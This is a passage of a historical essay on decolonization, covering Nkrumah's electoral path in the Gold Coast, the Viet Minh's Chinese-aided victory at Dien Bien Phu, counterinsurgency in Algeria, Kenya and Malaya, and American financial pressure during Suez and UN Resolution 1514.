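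But the British were already preparing an election. The general public would choose only 38 of the new assembly's 84 members. In February 1951 the CPP won 34 of those 38 seats, and Nkrumah won his from prison. The governor, Charles Arden-Clarke, released him and asked him to lead the government. Arden-Clarke could have kept him in prison, but the constitution was supposed to give Africans a share in government, which it could hardly do without the party most voters wanted.

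The Convention still had most of the lawyers, but it won only three seats. Advanced education had helped Africans make their case to British officials, but organization mattered more once ordinary people could vote.

Smith and Jeppesen cite the historian Martin Shipway's view that the colonial state was the prize that governments and nationalists fought over. Nkrumah's party, the CPP, gained control of the state in stages, while the civil service kept working. From 1951 its ministers learned to run departments alongside British officials. In 1954 the CPP won 72 of 104 seats in the first election in which all adults could vote.

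Opponents based in the Ashanti region then demanded a federation, and Britain wanted another election before setting a date for independence. In July 1956 the CPP won 71 seats with 57 percent of the vote, although only about half of registered voters took part. Ghana became independent on 6 March 1957. Nkrumah later argued in a book that such independence could leave much of the old outside control in place.

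The CPP never had to match Britain's police or army, because Britain had agreed to share power with whoever won the elections. Winning elections can't work against a ruler who ignores the results.

### The Viet Minh's army

France chose to reconquer Vietnam after the Second World War. It fought the Viet Minh, an independence movement that the Communist leader Ho Chi Minh had founded in 1941. The movement's commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, had attended a French secondary school, studied law and taught history. Marcel Bigeard, a French officer whom the Viet Minh captured at Dien Bien Phu, later admitted that the French army had thought the Vietnamese fit only to be drivers or nurses. Goscha, in *The Battle of Điện Biên Phủ*, also quotes him describing the weapons they had in 1945 as "a hodgepodge."

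The United States gave the Viet Minh's first armed groups some of their earliest weapons because they were fighting Japan, according to *Battle of Dien Bien Phu*, a Chemins de mémoire page from the French defense ministry. The Viet Minh proclaimed a republic in September 1945. Full-scale war with France began at the end of 1946, and the Viet Minh soon lost Hanoi. For the next three years they mostly fought as guerrillas from the northern hills.

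Mao Zedong's victory in the Chinese civil war in 1949 gave the Viet Minh a friendly neighbor. In January 1950 Ho arrived in China to ask for help. By his own account, he had walked barefoot for seventeen days. In *China and the French Indochina War*, Chen explains that Mao wanted to spread revolution but also to secure China's southern border. China sent 79 experienced commanders as advisers and trained Vietnamese troops on its own soil. Between April and September it delivered more than 14,000 guns, 1,700 machine guns and about 150 artillery pieces.

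That autumn Giap's army drove the French from their posts along the Chinese border and, by the Chinese count, destroyed seven battalions. The Viet Minh then had a supply route from China, which France could not attack without risking a much larger war.

But the new weapons did not immediately make the Viet Minh a match for the French. In 1951 they attacked three times in the lowlands around Hanoi and suffered heavy losses from French artillery. In November 1952 they attacked Na San, a fortified French camp in the highlands with about 12,000 troops supplied through an airstrip. Giap gave up within days, after his infantry ran into barbed wire, mines and machine-gun fire.

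Giap and his Chinese advisers concluded that they needed far more artillery to take such a camp. They would have to destroy the airstrip and use anti-aircraft guns to keep planes from dropping supplies by parachute. They would also need trucks from the Chinese border, porters for the places trucks couldn't reach, and enough rice for a long siege.

The French learned from Na San that fortified camps worked. In November 1953 their new commander, General Henri Navarre, dropped paratroopers into the valley of Dien Bien Phu, near Laos, and began to build a bigger camp there. He didn't believe the Viet Minh could bring heavy guns through the mountains or supply an army there for months.

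China meanwhile increased its help. *Aid, Chinese Communist*, an entry in the University of Quebec in Montreal's dictionary of the war, gives a Vietnamese figure of 21,517 tons of Chinese aid between May 1950 and June 1954. More than 40 percent of it arrived in the last eighteen months. The aid included American howitzers that Chinese forces had captured from the Chinese Nationalists and in Korea.

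The United States was also sending France weapons and advice. Haun and Jackson (2025) argue in *Lost in Translation* that China and the United States both tried to pass on methods they had developed in the Korean War, but that the Chinese offered a more effective combination of advice and assistance. Local conditions also favored the Vietnamese. China had refused in 1952 to send troops, so the Vietnamese had to learn to fight with these weapons themselves. Four of their anti-aircraft battalions were still training in China when Beijing sent them back for the siege.

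### Dien Bien Phu, 1954

Counts of the two forces differ, but all show that the French had far fewer men and guns. People's Army Newspaper's *Dien Bien Phu and the art of artillery* gives the highest figure for the Vietnamese artillery. It counts "batteries," probably meaning single guns, and seems to include mortars.

| | French side | Viet Minh side |
|---|---|---|
| Troops at the start of the siege | 12,000 (Goscha) or nearly 10,000 (Chemins de mémoire) | 51,000 regulars (Goscha) or 70,000 (Chemins de mémoire) |
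| Troops including French reinforcements | 16,000 (Goscha) or 15,000 (Chemins de mémoire) | |
| Artillery | About 28 howitzers, plus heavy mortars | Over 100 pieces (Chemins de mémoire), or 229 rising to 261 (People's Army Newspaper) |

About 600 trucks brought the weapons and ammunition most of the way. Technicians then took the guns apart, porters and animals carried the pieces into the hills, and other technicians put them back together in hidden positions. A total of 261,453 people worked as porters, at least half of them women. The Communists conscripted the porters and often took rice from peasants by force, in a region where earlier campaigns had caused famine. Dozens of work teams deserted under French bombing.

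Giap planned to attack in January 1954 but called it off because some of the guns were late and the French defenses were stronger than he had expected. He attacked on 13 March. The officer in charge of the French artillery had boasted that no enemy gun would fire three rounds before he destroyed it. Within four days, Vietnamese guns had made the airstrip largely unusable, and the French artillery officer had killed himself. Anti-aircraft fire forced French planes to drop supplies from as high as 6,500 feet. The last French position in the center of the camp surrendered on 7 May.

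Artillery caused about three-quarters of the French losses, so the siege would have gone very differently without the guns from China. Still, Goscha blames Navarre for the defeat, because Navarre knew in January that the guns were arriving and refused to cancel an offensive farther south that was tying up troops he needed. Chen gives more credit to China. In August 1953 the Vietnamese leaders decided, on Giap's initiative, to shift the fighting back to the lowlands, but the Chinese leaders persuaded them to keep it in the highlands. Chen's account draws heavily on Chinese official histories and an interview with one of the Chinese advisers, and both the official historians and the adviser had reason to play up China's part.

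The historian Martin Windrow, quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Dien Bien Phu*, calls this the first time a colonial independence movement outside Europe had grown from guerrilla bands into a conventional army that could beat a modern Western one in a pitched battle. According to Goscha, no anticolonial movement did it again in the twentieth century.

Even the Viet Minh had not caught up everywhere. In July Giap told the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that the French side still had about 470,000 troops to his 300,000, and that the overall balance had not changed. Many of the troops on the French side were Vietnamese, because Navarre had expanded the army of the French-backed Vietnamese state to 200,000 men. Giap thought he would need another three to five years to take all of Indochina.

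France probably could have gone on fighting, but support for the war had been falling in parliament and among the public before the siege began. In June parliament replaced the government with one led by Pierre Mendès France, who promised to reach a settlement by 20 July or resign. The settlement gave the Viet Minh the northern half of Vietnam, which they accepted partly because their people were exhausted and partly because they feared the United States would intervene.

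### When the ruled can catch up

Nkrumah and Giap succeeded under two conditions. Colonized people could learn or obtain what they lacked, and their rulers' advantage grew slowly enough for them to catch up.

The skills and weapons were useful to anyone who had them. An American howitzer could pass from the Chinese Nationalists to the Communists and then to the Viet Minh, and still work for any trained crew with ammunition. But someone outside the ruler's control had to be willing to supply the weapons. China had its own reasons to help the Viet Minh and bordered Vietnam. The rebels in Madagascar in 1947 were on an island and had no such neighbor.

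A simple calculation shows why the rulers' own rate of improvement matters. If each side's strength doubles at a steady rate, then:

*years to catch up = doublings needed to close the gap ÷ (the ruled's doublings per year − the ruler's doublings per year)*

Suppose a ruler starts out four times as strong as the people he rules, and they double their strength every two years. If his strength stays the same, they catch up in four years. If he doubles his strength every four years, they catch up in eight. If he also doubles it every two years, they never catch up, however much they learn.

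The Viet Minh won without matching France's overall strength. The outcome depended on the strength that France could and would use in the valley of Dien Bien Phu. Less than sixteen months after attacking Na San, the Viet Minh attacked Dien Bien Phu, having learned in between how to take a fortified camp. Meanwhile, the French had built much the same kind of camp again, and Paris had refused to send Navarre more troops. France's allies had atomic bombs by then, but none used one to save the garrison.

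In the Gold Coast, the rulers' methods changed even less. British ways of running a newspaper, a court or an election were much the same in 1951 as when Nkrumah was a student, so what he and the lawyers had learned was still useful.

The Belgian Congo shows that a colony could gain formal independence without first catching up with its rulers. Belgium allowed many Congolese to go to primary school but very few to go further. At independence in June 1960, the colony had fewer than thirty university graduates by the usual estimates, and its army had no Congolese officers. By the standards of Ghana or Vietnam, the Congolese had hardly begun to catch up.

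Rationing education therefore did not save Belgian rule, but it left the new government with very few people trained to run a state. The Congolese may also have gained from what other colonized peoples had learned. By 1960 Belgium had seen France lose in Vietnam and Britain hand over the Gold Coast, so it had less reason to believe its own colony would be different.

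## Algeria, Kenya and Malaya: withdrawal despite military success

Belgium gave up the Congo without a war, but France fought in Algeria, and Britain in Kenya and Malaya. Both had much better military results than France had at Dien Bien Phu. By 1960 the French army had broken up most of the rebel units inside Algeria. The British had beaten the Kenyan rebels by the end of 1956, and by then the guerrillas in Malaya no longer seriously threatened the government. Yet Malaya became independent in 1957, Algeria in 1962 and Kenya in 1963.

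All three campaigns were counterinsurgencies, in which a government uses military, police and political action to defeat an armed rebellion. Killing or capturing rebels gave each government more time, but each still needed a political arrangement that could last without a large army to enforce it.

### Algeria: winning on the ground

Algeria had about one million European settlers and about nine million Muslims. France had been there since 1830 and legally treated the north of the country as part of France. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt on 1 November 1954 with attacks across Algeria. A few days later the interior minister, François Mitterrand, declared that "the only negotiation is war," according to the political scientist Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975).

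France had two alternatives to fighting. It could make Algeria's Muslims fully equal citizens, but hardly anyone in France was willing to share power with them or pay for their schools and benefits. Or it could leave, but the settlers had powerful allies in parliament and in an army that had just lost Indochina. Repression must have looked safer, because it had usually worked in Algeria before.

Refusing equality probably helped the rebels. The political scientist Adria Lawrence found that movements in French colonies turned to independence where France had rejected their demands for equal rights (discussed in McAllister, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015, *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 18*). Where France granted those rights, as in Martinique and Réunion, few people sought independence. But these were small places with a long history of French rule, and Paul MacDonald, one of the reviewers, questions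 how much we can learn from them about the rest of the empire.

The French force in Algeria eventually reached 400,000 men. In January 1957 the government gave General Jacques Massu and his paratroopers full powers in Algiers, where the FLN was setting off bombs. The paratroopers broke a general strike within a month. By the autumn they had killed or captured most of the city's FLN activists, and the attacks almost stopped.

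In the countryside, the FLN depended on men and weapons from Tunisia and Morocco, which had become independent in 1956. The French closed both borders with electric fences and minefields and moved people out of the surrounding areas. The navy intercepted about ten ships carrying arms. In 1955 and 1956 the rebels captured about as many weapons as they lost, but in 1957 they lost four for each one they gained.

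General Maurice Challe took over the French command and in 1959 began clearing Algeria one sector at a time. He concentrated his best troops in each sector and used helicopters to pursue the rebels into the mountains. FLN units became smaller and less experienced, and many didn't last long. In June 1960 the rebel commander in the region around Algiers opened talks with the French on his own. Ferhat Abbas, who led the FLN's government in exile, warned his colleagues that without fresh troops, weapons and money, the forces inside Algeria could not survive long, let alone win.

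More Algerians fought for France than for the FLN. In May 1958, when the FLN was near its strongest, it had about 20,000 regular fighters in Algeria and another 20,000 to 30,000 poorly armed auxiliaries. France had 88,000 Muslims on its side then, and around 200,000 by 1961. Some of these men opposed the FLN, which had killed many Algerians, while others needed the pay or the protection.

But these numbers did not show that most Muslims wanted French rule. Many defied the FLN by voting in the referendums of 1958 and 1961, but the French army watched the voting, and the second referendum offered self-determination. In December 1960, when President Charles de Gaulle visited Algeria, large Muslim crowds marched through Algiers and other cities with FLN flags. More than a hundred people died in the violence. The army had controlled Algiers for three years without changing what these people wanted.

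### Torture and opposition in France

Massu's men tortured suspects to find out who was planting bombs and where the leaders were hiding. This helped them destroy the network, but they could not keep the torture secret. Henri Alleg, a Communist newspaper editor whom the paratroopers had tortured, described the electric shocks and near-drowning in *La Question*, published in early 1958. The government seized the book, but only after tens of thousands of copies had sold. General Jacques de Bollardière asked to be relieved of his command because of the army's methods, and spent 60 days under arrest in a fortress for criticizing them publicly.

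Merom (2012) explains in *The Development of a Normative Difference in France, and Its Consequences* that several ideological camps opposed the Algerian War, or some part of it, for different reasons. Some objected only to torture, for example, while others supported Algerian independence.

Mack thinks French opposition to the war came mainly from the harm it was doing to France, rather than from sympathy for Algerians. Few French people liked the FLN. Conscripts were serving for more than two years, and between 25,000 and 30,000 French soldiers died in the war. A conservative estimate of the FLN's dead is 140,000, and other estimates are two or three times as high. The exposure of torture probably still mattered, because it made the war harder to defend to families already worried about their sons.

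### De Gaulle's change of course

On 13 May 1958, settlers in Algiers stormed the main government building, fearing that a new government in Paris would negotiate. Army commanders sided with them and called for de Gaulle, the wartime leader of the Free French, to take power. Paratroopers from Algeria then seized Corsica, and the army seemed ready to move on Paris. Parliament made de Gaulle prime minister on 1 June, and that autumn French voters approved a new constitution with a much stronger president.

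The officers and settlers believed they had put a defender of French Algeria in power. But in September 1959 de Gaulle offered Algerians a choice that included independence. In January 1961 about three-quarters of those voting in mainland France approved self-determination.

Historians disagree about whether de Gaulle had meant to leave Algeria from the start, and his early statements were vague enough to support either view. By April 1961 he was telling journalists that Algeria cost France more than it brought in. He also wanted a modern army with nuclear weapons, and much of the army he had was occupied guarding Algerian roads and farms. He could probably have kept up the war for years, since Challe was winning it, but he would then have had to govern millions of hostile people indefinitely.

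The FLN's fighting strength had been falling since the spring of 1958, but it began to recover once de Gaulle announced that France would not impose a solution. Algerians now had good reason to expect the FLN to govern them, just as Indian policemen in 1946 had expected to serve a new government.

### The generals' putsch, April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961 paratroopers from the Foreign Legion took control of Algiers. Four retired generals led them: Challe himself, Raoul Salan, Edmond Jouhaud and André Zeller. The generals wanted to keep Algeria French and believed that de Gaulle was throwing away a victory the army had already won.

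Most of the soldiers in Algeria, however, were conscripts who wanted to go home. On 23 April de Gaulle appeared on television in uniform and forbade anyone to obey the generals. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many then refused orders. Some cut communications or locked up officers who supported the coup. Air force crews flew transport planes to France so that the rebels could not use them to invade. In France, millions of workers held a one-hour strike in protest against the coup. The coup collapsed after four days.

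The conscripts' disobedience was only part of the reason the generals failed. Only a few regiments had fully joined them, and many senior officers were waiting to see who would win. But Challe needed the conscripts to run the bases, drive the trucks and hold the countryside, so he could not have continued the war without them. As the consent theory would predict, the generals lost power when men they depended on stopped obeying, but these men were French, and the FLN had no authority over them.

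Talks between France and the FLN opened at Evian the next month. They stalled over the Sahara, where France had found oil and was testing nuclear weapons, until de Gaulle accepted that it belonged to Algeria. The two sides signed an agreement on 18 March 1962. France kept a naval base and its test sites for a limited time, and French companies kept their oil rights, but the FLN had won what it had fought for. About 90 percent of voters in mainland France approved the agreement.

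The Secret Army Organization, a group of settlers and deserters led by Salan, tried to wreck the peace agreement by bombing and shooting Muslims. Most of the million settlers fled within the year. France disarmed most of its Muslim auxiliaries and left them behind, and Algerians killed thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands.

### Kenya: defeating the rebels and choosing their rivals

The Kenyan rebellion began among the Kikuyu, many of whom had lost land to white settlers or worked on settlers' farms with few rights. The rebels, whom the British called Mau Mau, bound their supporters with secret oaths and attacked Kikuyu who worked with the government. In October 1952 the governor declared a state of emergency. His government arrested Jomo Kenyatta, the colony's best-known African politician, and a court convicted him, on very weak evidence, of directing the movement.

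In Kenya, the British cut the Mau Mau fighters off from the people who fed them. In April 1954 troops sealed off Nairobi and sent tens of thousands of Kikuyu to camps. The government then forced more than a million people into guarded villages surrounded by ditches and barbed wire. Official figures put the number of detainees at about 80,000, but some historians think it was at least twice that. Guards beat and tortured many detainees to make them renounce their Mau Mau oaths. The government also hanged more than 1,000 people convicted in its courts.

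Much of the fighting was between Kenyans. Thousands of Kikuyu loyalists joined the Home Guard, some because they owned land or held office, others to protect their families or take revenge. The government rewarded them with land, jobs and better access to the vote in the 1957 elections, the first for African members. The rebels killed about 1,800 African civilians and 32 white settlers. The official count of rebels killed was around 11,000.

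By the end of 1956 the British had captured the main rebel leader, Dedan Kimathi, and withdrawn the army from operations. But in March 1959 guards at Hola camp beat eleven detainees to death, and officials at first blamed their drinking water. The deaths embarrassed Harold Macmillan's government in parliament and made it harder to argue that Britain was governing Kenya for the good of its people.

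At a conference in London in early 1960, the new colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, accepted that Africans would have a majority in Kenya's legislature. The settlers had expected the defeat of Mau Mau to secure their position for many years. Macleod later said that any other policy would have led to terrible bloodshed in Africa. The rebellion in Kenya was over, and he evidently did not think Britain was about to lose there, but he expected another rebellion to do far more harm than keeping the colony could justify.

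Britain's victory still had a large effect on who inherited power. Kenyatta, whom the British had freed in 1961, led Kenya to independence in December 1963. He protected private property, and Britain helped fund the purchase of settlers' farms. Many loyalists kept the land and posts they had gained during the war. Former rebels had little influence over the new government, and Mau Mau remained banned until 2003.

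### Malaya: independence as a way to win

In Malaya, Britain offered independence while it was still fighting Communist guerrillas, partly because the offer made them easier to beat. The guerrillas numbered about 8,000 at their peak. Most came from the Chinese minority, and they got food and information from rural Chinese who farmed without legal title at the edge of the jungle.

From 1950 the British in Malaya moved about half a million people into fenced settlements called New Villages. The British also controlled the supply of rice, so guerrillas looking for food risked being ambushed. The villages were miserable at first, but many later got schools, clinics and legal title to land. The policy would have been much harder to apply to the Malays, who were the largest community and had few reasons to support the rebels.

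Sir Gerald Templer took charge in 1952 with a public promise that Malaya would become self-governing. Britain also made citizenship available to more Chinese. In 1955 an alliance of Malay, Chinese and Indian parties won 51 of the 52 elected seats in the legislature. Its leader, Tunku Abdul Rahman, met the Communist leader Chin Peng that December, but the Tunku refused to legalize the Communist Party, and the talks failed. From then on, the Communists were fighting elected Malayans who were close to gaining independence without them.

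In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, MacDonald credits "timely constitutional concessions" with dampening nationalist demands in Malaya. They also protected what Britain most wanted to keep. After independence in August 1957, British companies kept producing rubber and tin, Malaya stayed in the sterling area, and British troops remained to help defend it. The new government ended the Emergency in 1960.

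France could not easily have copied this in Algeria. It had rigged elections there in 1948, which discredited Muslim politicians who were willing to work within French rule, and the FLN killed or absorbed many of those who remained. By the time de Gaulle wanted to negotiate with someone other than the FLN, nobody else had much of a following. Algeria's million settlers also had enough votes and allies in Paris to block reforms, while Malaya's British residents were mostly officials, planters and businessmen who expected to retire to Britain.

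### Madagascar: when repression worked

France sometimes crushed a revolt and stayed for years afterwards. On the night of 29 March 1947, rebels in Madagascar attacked army posts and plantations. France sent reinforcements, many of them African colonial troops, and had ended the revolt by the end of 1948. It also banned the main nationalist party and put the party's members of the French parliament on trial. The party's leaders denied ordering the attacks. The official French count was about 11,000 dead, while some historians have suggested 100,000.

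No comparable revolt followed. Madagascar became independent only in 1960, along with most of French Africa, under Philibert Tsiranana, who favored close ties with France. Repression had removed the most determined nationalists from politics for over a decade, which allowed a leader the French preferred to take power.

The rebels were isolated on their island and had few modern weapons. Most French families had no sons in the fighting, which ended before many people in France took much notice. The FLN also lost most of its battles, but it kept its organization abroad and enough fighters inside Algeria that France had to maintain a conscript army there.

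### Why victory did not settle the matter

Mack starts from the fact that rebels in a colony cannot invade the metropole. The war is total for the rebels, because a foreign power occupies their country, but it can only be limited for the metropole, whose survival is not at stake. In a limited war, the army has to compete for money with welfare programs and other government spending. As the war continues, more people object to the deaths, taxes and conscription, and the disputes themselves hurt the government politically.

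Sending more troops makes the problem worse at home. A government that spreads its soldiers out to control territory exposes small groups to attack, but concentrating them leaves other areas unguarded. It can escape this choice only by sending more men. France held Indochina for about sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, according to Mack. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 men there and was losing. The rebels only need to survive and keep inflicting losses.

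Mack's argument fits Algeria well, but Kenya and Malaya much less well. The war in Kenya was fairly cheap for Britain, and Mack notes that Britain faced few outside constraints there. He treats Malaya as an exception because the division between Malays and Chinese kept the rebels from uniting the population. Neither war divided Britain the way the war in Algeria divided France. British governments gave way mainly because they could leave on acceptable terms and did not care enough about staying to risk a bigger war.

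Mack's theory also has to account for settlers, for whom the war was not limited because they stood to lose their land and political power. They resisted withdrawal long after many people in the metropole wanted it. This helps explain why the mere fear of negotiations set off a revolt in Algiers in 1958, while Mendès France had negotiated France's exit from Indochina within weeks.

Merom argues that democracies lose small wars at home, when a critical minority turns the military contest into an argument about ideas. A government needs society to supply soldiers, but many educated citizens will accept neither the casualties nor the brutality that might win the war. An army that takes more care to spare civilians may lose more of its own soldiers, while greater brutality will lead more citizens to object.

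Governments can weaken this pressure by using soldiers whose deaths few voters will notice. About 92,000 men died on the French side in Indochina, of whom only a little over 20,000 were French. In Algeria, France sent conscripts from ordinary families, and fewer deaths caused a much deeper crisis. The comparison supports Merom's argument, though the settlers and the threat of a military coup also made Algeria more divisive.

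MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, asks why governments have become less successful at counterinsurgency over time. He rejects explanations based on how their armies are organized and trained, or on deadlier or more motivated rebels. His argument is a reason not to explain the trend with Algeria alone. Challe's army there was well organized and won most of its battles, while the Malayan guerrillas were highly motivated and lost.

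### Would a dictatorship have held on?

If public opposition ends small wars, a government that can silence the public should do better in them. The Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolt of 1956 within days, and Soviet citizens could not organize against the intervention. Roger Trinquier, a French officer who had served in the Battle of Algiers, drew the same conclusion and argued that France would have to reorganize its own society to win such wars. Mack thinks Trinquier's argument was logical but politically unrealistic.

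He concedes that censorship and repression help a government keep fighting, but argues that the people who run a dictatorship also compete for money and disagree about what a war is worth. When he wrote, Portugal's dictatorship was still fighting in Africa, and he pointed to "modernizing technocrats" who wanted to join the European Community instead. Portuguese officers overthrew the regime in April 1974, after he had finished the article.

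Hungary is also a poor test of what censorship can do, because the revolt ended before people could tire of the fighting. Soviet leaders believed that losing control of Eastern Europe would threaten their security, so they had far more at stake than Britain did in Kenya. A democracy with the same fears might have fought just as hard.

Lyall (2010) points out in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* that most studies of the question have looked only at democracies, so they can show that democracies lose such wars but not that dictatorships would have won them. Some later statistical comparisons find no difference between the two after accounting for how some kinds of government are less likely to face a rebellion. Others find that democracies do worse only if they also give most groups in society a share of political power. Colonial France held free elections at home but denied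 most Algerians an equal vote, so it fits neither category neatly.

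## Suez and the United Nations: outside pressure and the rush to independence

French voters and conscripts took years to turn against the war in Algeria. But in 1956, the United States stopped a British and French war in Egypt within about a week and forced their troops to leave before the end of the year, mainly by withholding money and oil.

Egypt was already independent, and the last British troops had left their base beside the Suez Canal in June 1956. On 26 July the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the international company that ran the canal. Britain, France and Israel secretly planned an attack. Israel invaded the Sinai on 29 October, and Britain and France began bombing Egypt two days later. Their troops landed on 5 November, supposedly to protect the canal from the fighting. By then the UN General Assembly had passed an American resolution calling for a cease-fire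 and a withdrawal.

### How the United States forced a retreat

Britain had fixed the pound at $2.80 in 1949. When people sold pounds, the Bank of England had to buy them with dollars to keep the price up, so it could defend the rate only while it had dollars. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, explains that the Bank tried always to keep at least $2 billion in reserves, because it thought traders would take a smaller reserve as a sign that devaluation was coming.

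Britain's reserves were $2,385 million at the end of June, according to Hansard (1956). They fell by $279 million in November alone, to $1,965 million (Hansard). At the fixed exchange rate, the loss for the whole month was about £100 million, although Harold Macmillan, then chancellor, is supposed to have told the cabinet on 6 November that this much had gone in a week.

Britain's trade was in good shape. The Spectator (1956) insisted that the country did not face an economic crisis. People were selling pounds because they expected a devaluation, and a large enough promise of dollars would have stopped them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, could make such a promise, but only with American support.

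On 6 November the cabinet agreed to a cease-fire. Macmillan thought this would be enough to get American help, but the US government wanted the troops out as well. The US Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, replied that he would support Britain when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations."

Oil was the other problem, because the Egyptians had sunk ships in the canal and saboteurs in Syria had wrecked three pumping stations on the pipeline from Iraq. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records a warning on 8 November that Europe had about two weeks' supply of crude oil. The American oil companies had a plan to send more, but President Dwight Eisenhower decided to consider using it only once a cease-fire was in place and a UN force was working in Egypt. In mid-November officials still thought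 the time "had not yet come," according to the U.S. State Department, and did not start the plan until the end of the month.

The Americans had reasons to wait besides punishing Britain and France. Saudi Arabia had banned oil shipments to both countries, and the Americans feared that Arab governments would cut off oil to everyone if the United States seemed to be rescuing the invaders. Even the American plan relied on 800,000 barrels a day from the Middle East. The acting secretary of state, Herbert Hoover Jr., wanted to increase production at once because he expected Europeans to blame the United States for rationing.

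On 3 December Britain announced that it would withdraw, and the cabinet set a deadline of 22 December. Humphrey, who had been resisting any IMF loan above $561 million, astonished the British the same day by proposing $1.3 billion. The IMF's board approved the package on 10 December, with $561.47 million available immediately and $738.53 million in reserve (Hansard). Only Egypt abstained, even though the IMF's rules forbade lending to cover a large and sustained flight of capital, which was more or less what Britain had.

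France was less exposed to financial pressure because it had already drawn what it could from the IMF in October, but it was fighting under a British commander and could hardly continue alone. Origins' *The Suez Crisis (1956)* recounts that Soviet leaders had also threatened London and Paris with weapons of mass destruction. The threat may have hurried the cease-fire, but it doesn't explain why Britain held on for another month and then gave way on the day it needed the loan.

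Egypt added to the pressure by refusing to let anyone clear the canal until the invaders left. Tankers from Aden to London had to sail 10,400 miles around Africa instead of 4,400. The Petroleum Industry Research Foundation's *The Middle East* (1956) predicted in December that Europe would have to use 15 to 20 percent less oil for at least three or four months.

### What Suez changed in the colonies

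Suez had a limited effect on colonial policy, although it is often treated as the moment the British Empire ended. Sudan, Morocco and Tunisia had become independent earlier in 1956. Britain had already announced the date of the Gold Coast's independence and agreed on a target date for Malaya's. Macmillan did not speed up withdrawal from most of the other colonies until after the 1959 election. France stayed in Algeria for more than five years after Suez.

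Suez showed that Britain could not fight a major war against American wishes, at least while it had to defend the pound. But the two countries soon resumed cooperation, and Britain could still send soldiers abroad if the United States approved. In July 1958 British troops landed in Jordan with American support, while American troops were landing in Lebanon.

### Why both superpowers opposed empire, and when Washington made exceptions

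The United States had begun as a colony in revolt, and its businesses disliked being shut out of imperial markets. It also had less need for colonies of its own. *Decolonization as Moment and Process* notes that it preferred military bases and informal influence to direct rule. In 1956 it had a more immediate reason to oppose Britain and France. It was condemning the Soviet Union for invading Hungary and, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *America And The Suez Crisis*, wanted to dissociate itself from European colonialism.

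Soviet doctrine held that capitalist countries needed colonies to survive, so helping colonies become independent would weaken the West. New states could also become allies or at least vote with Moscow at the UN. The Soviet Union had little to lose by supporting independence because it had no overseas colonies and did not consider its control of Eastern Europe or Central Asia colonial.

The United States broadly wanted colonies to become independent under governments it found acceptable, so it opposed colonial rule less strongly where Communists were likely to take over. It had threatened to cut off aid to the Netherlands over Indonesia, but by 1954 it was paying for most of France's war in Indochina. In British Guiana, in South America, it pressed Britain to delay independence. The Kennedy administration feared that Cheddi Jagan, the elected leader, would create another Cuba, and the CIA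 secretly supported his opponents. Britain changed the voting system, Jagan lost office in 1964, and the colony became independent two years later under his rival.

### From the Atlantic Charter to Resolution 1514

In August 1941 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill issued the Atlantic Charter, a statement of war aims that recognized the right of all peoples to choose their form of government. Churchill told parliament the next month that it referred mainly to countries under Nazi rule, but Roosevelt said in 1942 that it applied to the whole world. Colonial nationalists preferred Roosevelt's reading and quoted the charter against Britain.

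The UN Charter of 1945 mentioned the self-determination of peoples, but members that ruled ordinary colonies agreed only to develop "self-government" and send the UN statistics on economic, social and educational conditions. The Charter went further for trust territories, mostly former German or Italian colonies that other countries governed under UN supervision. There, independence was an explicit aim, inhabitants could petition the UN, and UN missions came to inspect.

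Fifteen years later the Assembly dropped most of this caution. In September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a declaration demanding immediate independence for all colonies. The Assembly rejected the Soviet text and on 14 December adopted one from 43 African and Asian states. Resolution 1514 declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination and that subjecting them to foreign rule denies their human rights. It called for an end to armed repression and for immediate steps to transfer power. It also declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delay, rejecting the argument colonial governments used most.

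The vote was 89 to none. Nine countries abstained: Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal, Spain, South Africa, Australia, the Dominican Republic and the United States. Macmillan had personally asked Eisenhower to abstain, and some members of the American delegation were openly unhappy about the abstention.

The resolution declared alien rule contrary to the UN Charter. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, although governments and courts later treated this one as evidence of what the law had become. *Decolonization as Moment and Process* therefore overstates the resolution's effect when it calls the change legally binding and says that alien rule became a crime against international law.

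The resolution would have passed with at least 72 votes even without the seventeen countries that had joined the UN that autumn. The new members made more difference afterward. Each colony that became independent gained a vote, so the majority against colonial rule kept growing. In 1961 the Assembly created a committee to monitor how the resolution was carried out, and colonial governments had to defend their rule over each remaining territory before states that had recently been colonies.

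### The rush, 1957–1964

Ghana's independence in 1957 gave nationalists elsewhere in Africa a working example and a place to meet. In September 1958 Charles de Gaulle asked France's colonies to approve a new constitution that would keep them in a French-led Community. They could vote no and become independent at once, but France would then stop helping them.

Only Guinea voted no, with more than 95 percent against. It became independent on 2 October. French officials left within weeks, taking files and equipment, and France cut off aid. But Ghana offered a loan, the Soviet bloc sent help, and Guinea was in the UN by December. The colonies that had voted yes could see that leaving was possible, though it meant losing French aid and officials. France had learned that punishing one colony didn't make the others want to stay. In 1960 it changed the constitution so that colonies could become independent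 without leaving the Community, and nearly all of them became independent that year.

In August 1958 de Gaulle made his offer in Brazzaville, across the river from Leopoldville, the capital of the Belgian Congo. Congolese leaders soon demanded a timetable of their own. In December one of them, Patrice Lumumba, attended a conference of African nationalists in Ghana and came home calling for independence. On 4 January 1959 the authorities in Leopoldville refused to allow a political meeting, and dozens of people died in the riots that followed.

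Three years earlier, a Belgian professor had caused a scandal by proposing that the Congo become independent in thirty years. Nine days after the riots, the Belgian government promised independence without giving a date. In parts of the lower Congo, people stopped paying taxes and obeying officials. Belgium could not legally send conscripts to the colony against their will, and few Belgians wanted a war like France's in Algeria. In January 1960, Congolese delegates at a conference in Brussels demanded independence that summer, and the government agreed to 30 June. It apparently expected Belgian officers, civil servants and mining companies to go on running much of the country.

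The Congolese army mutinied within a week of independence. Belgium sent troops back in, and the mining province of Katanga seceded with Belgian support. White settlers elsewhere in Africa took this as proof that majority rule meant chaos. Many British officials also thought Belgium had moved too fast. But Belgium had prepared so little because it had assumed it could wait, so they could not conclude that waiting was safe.

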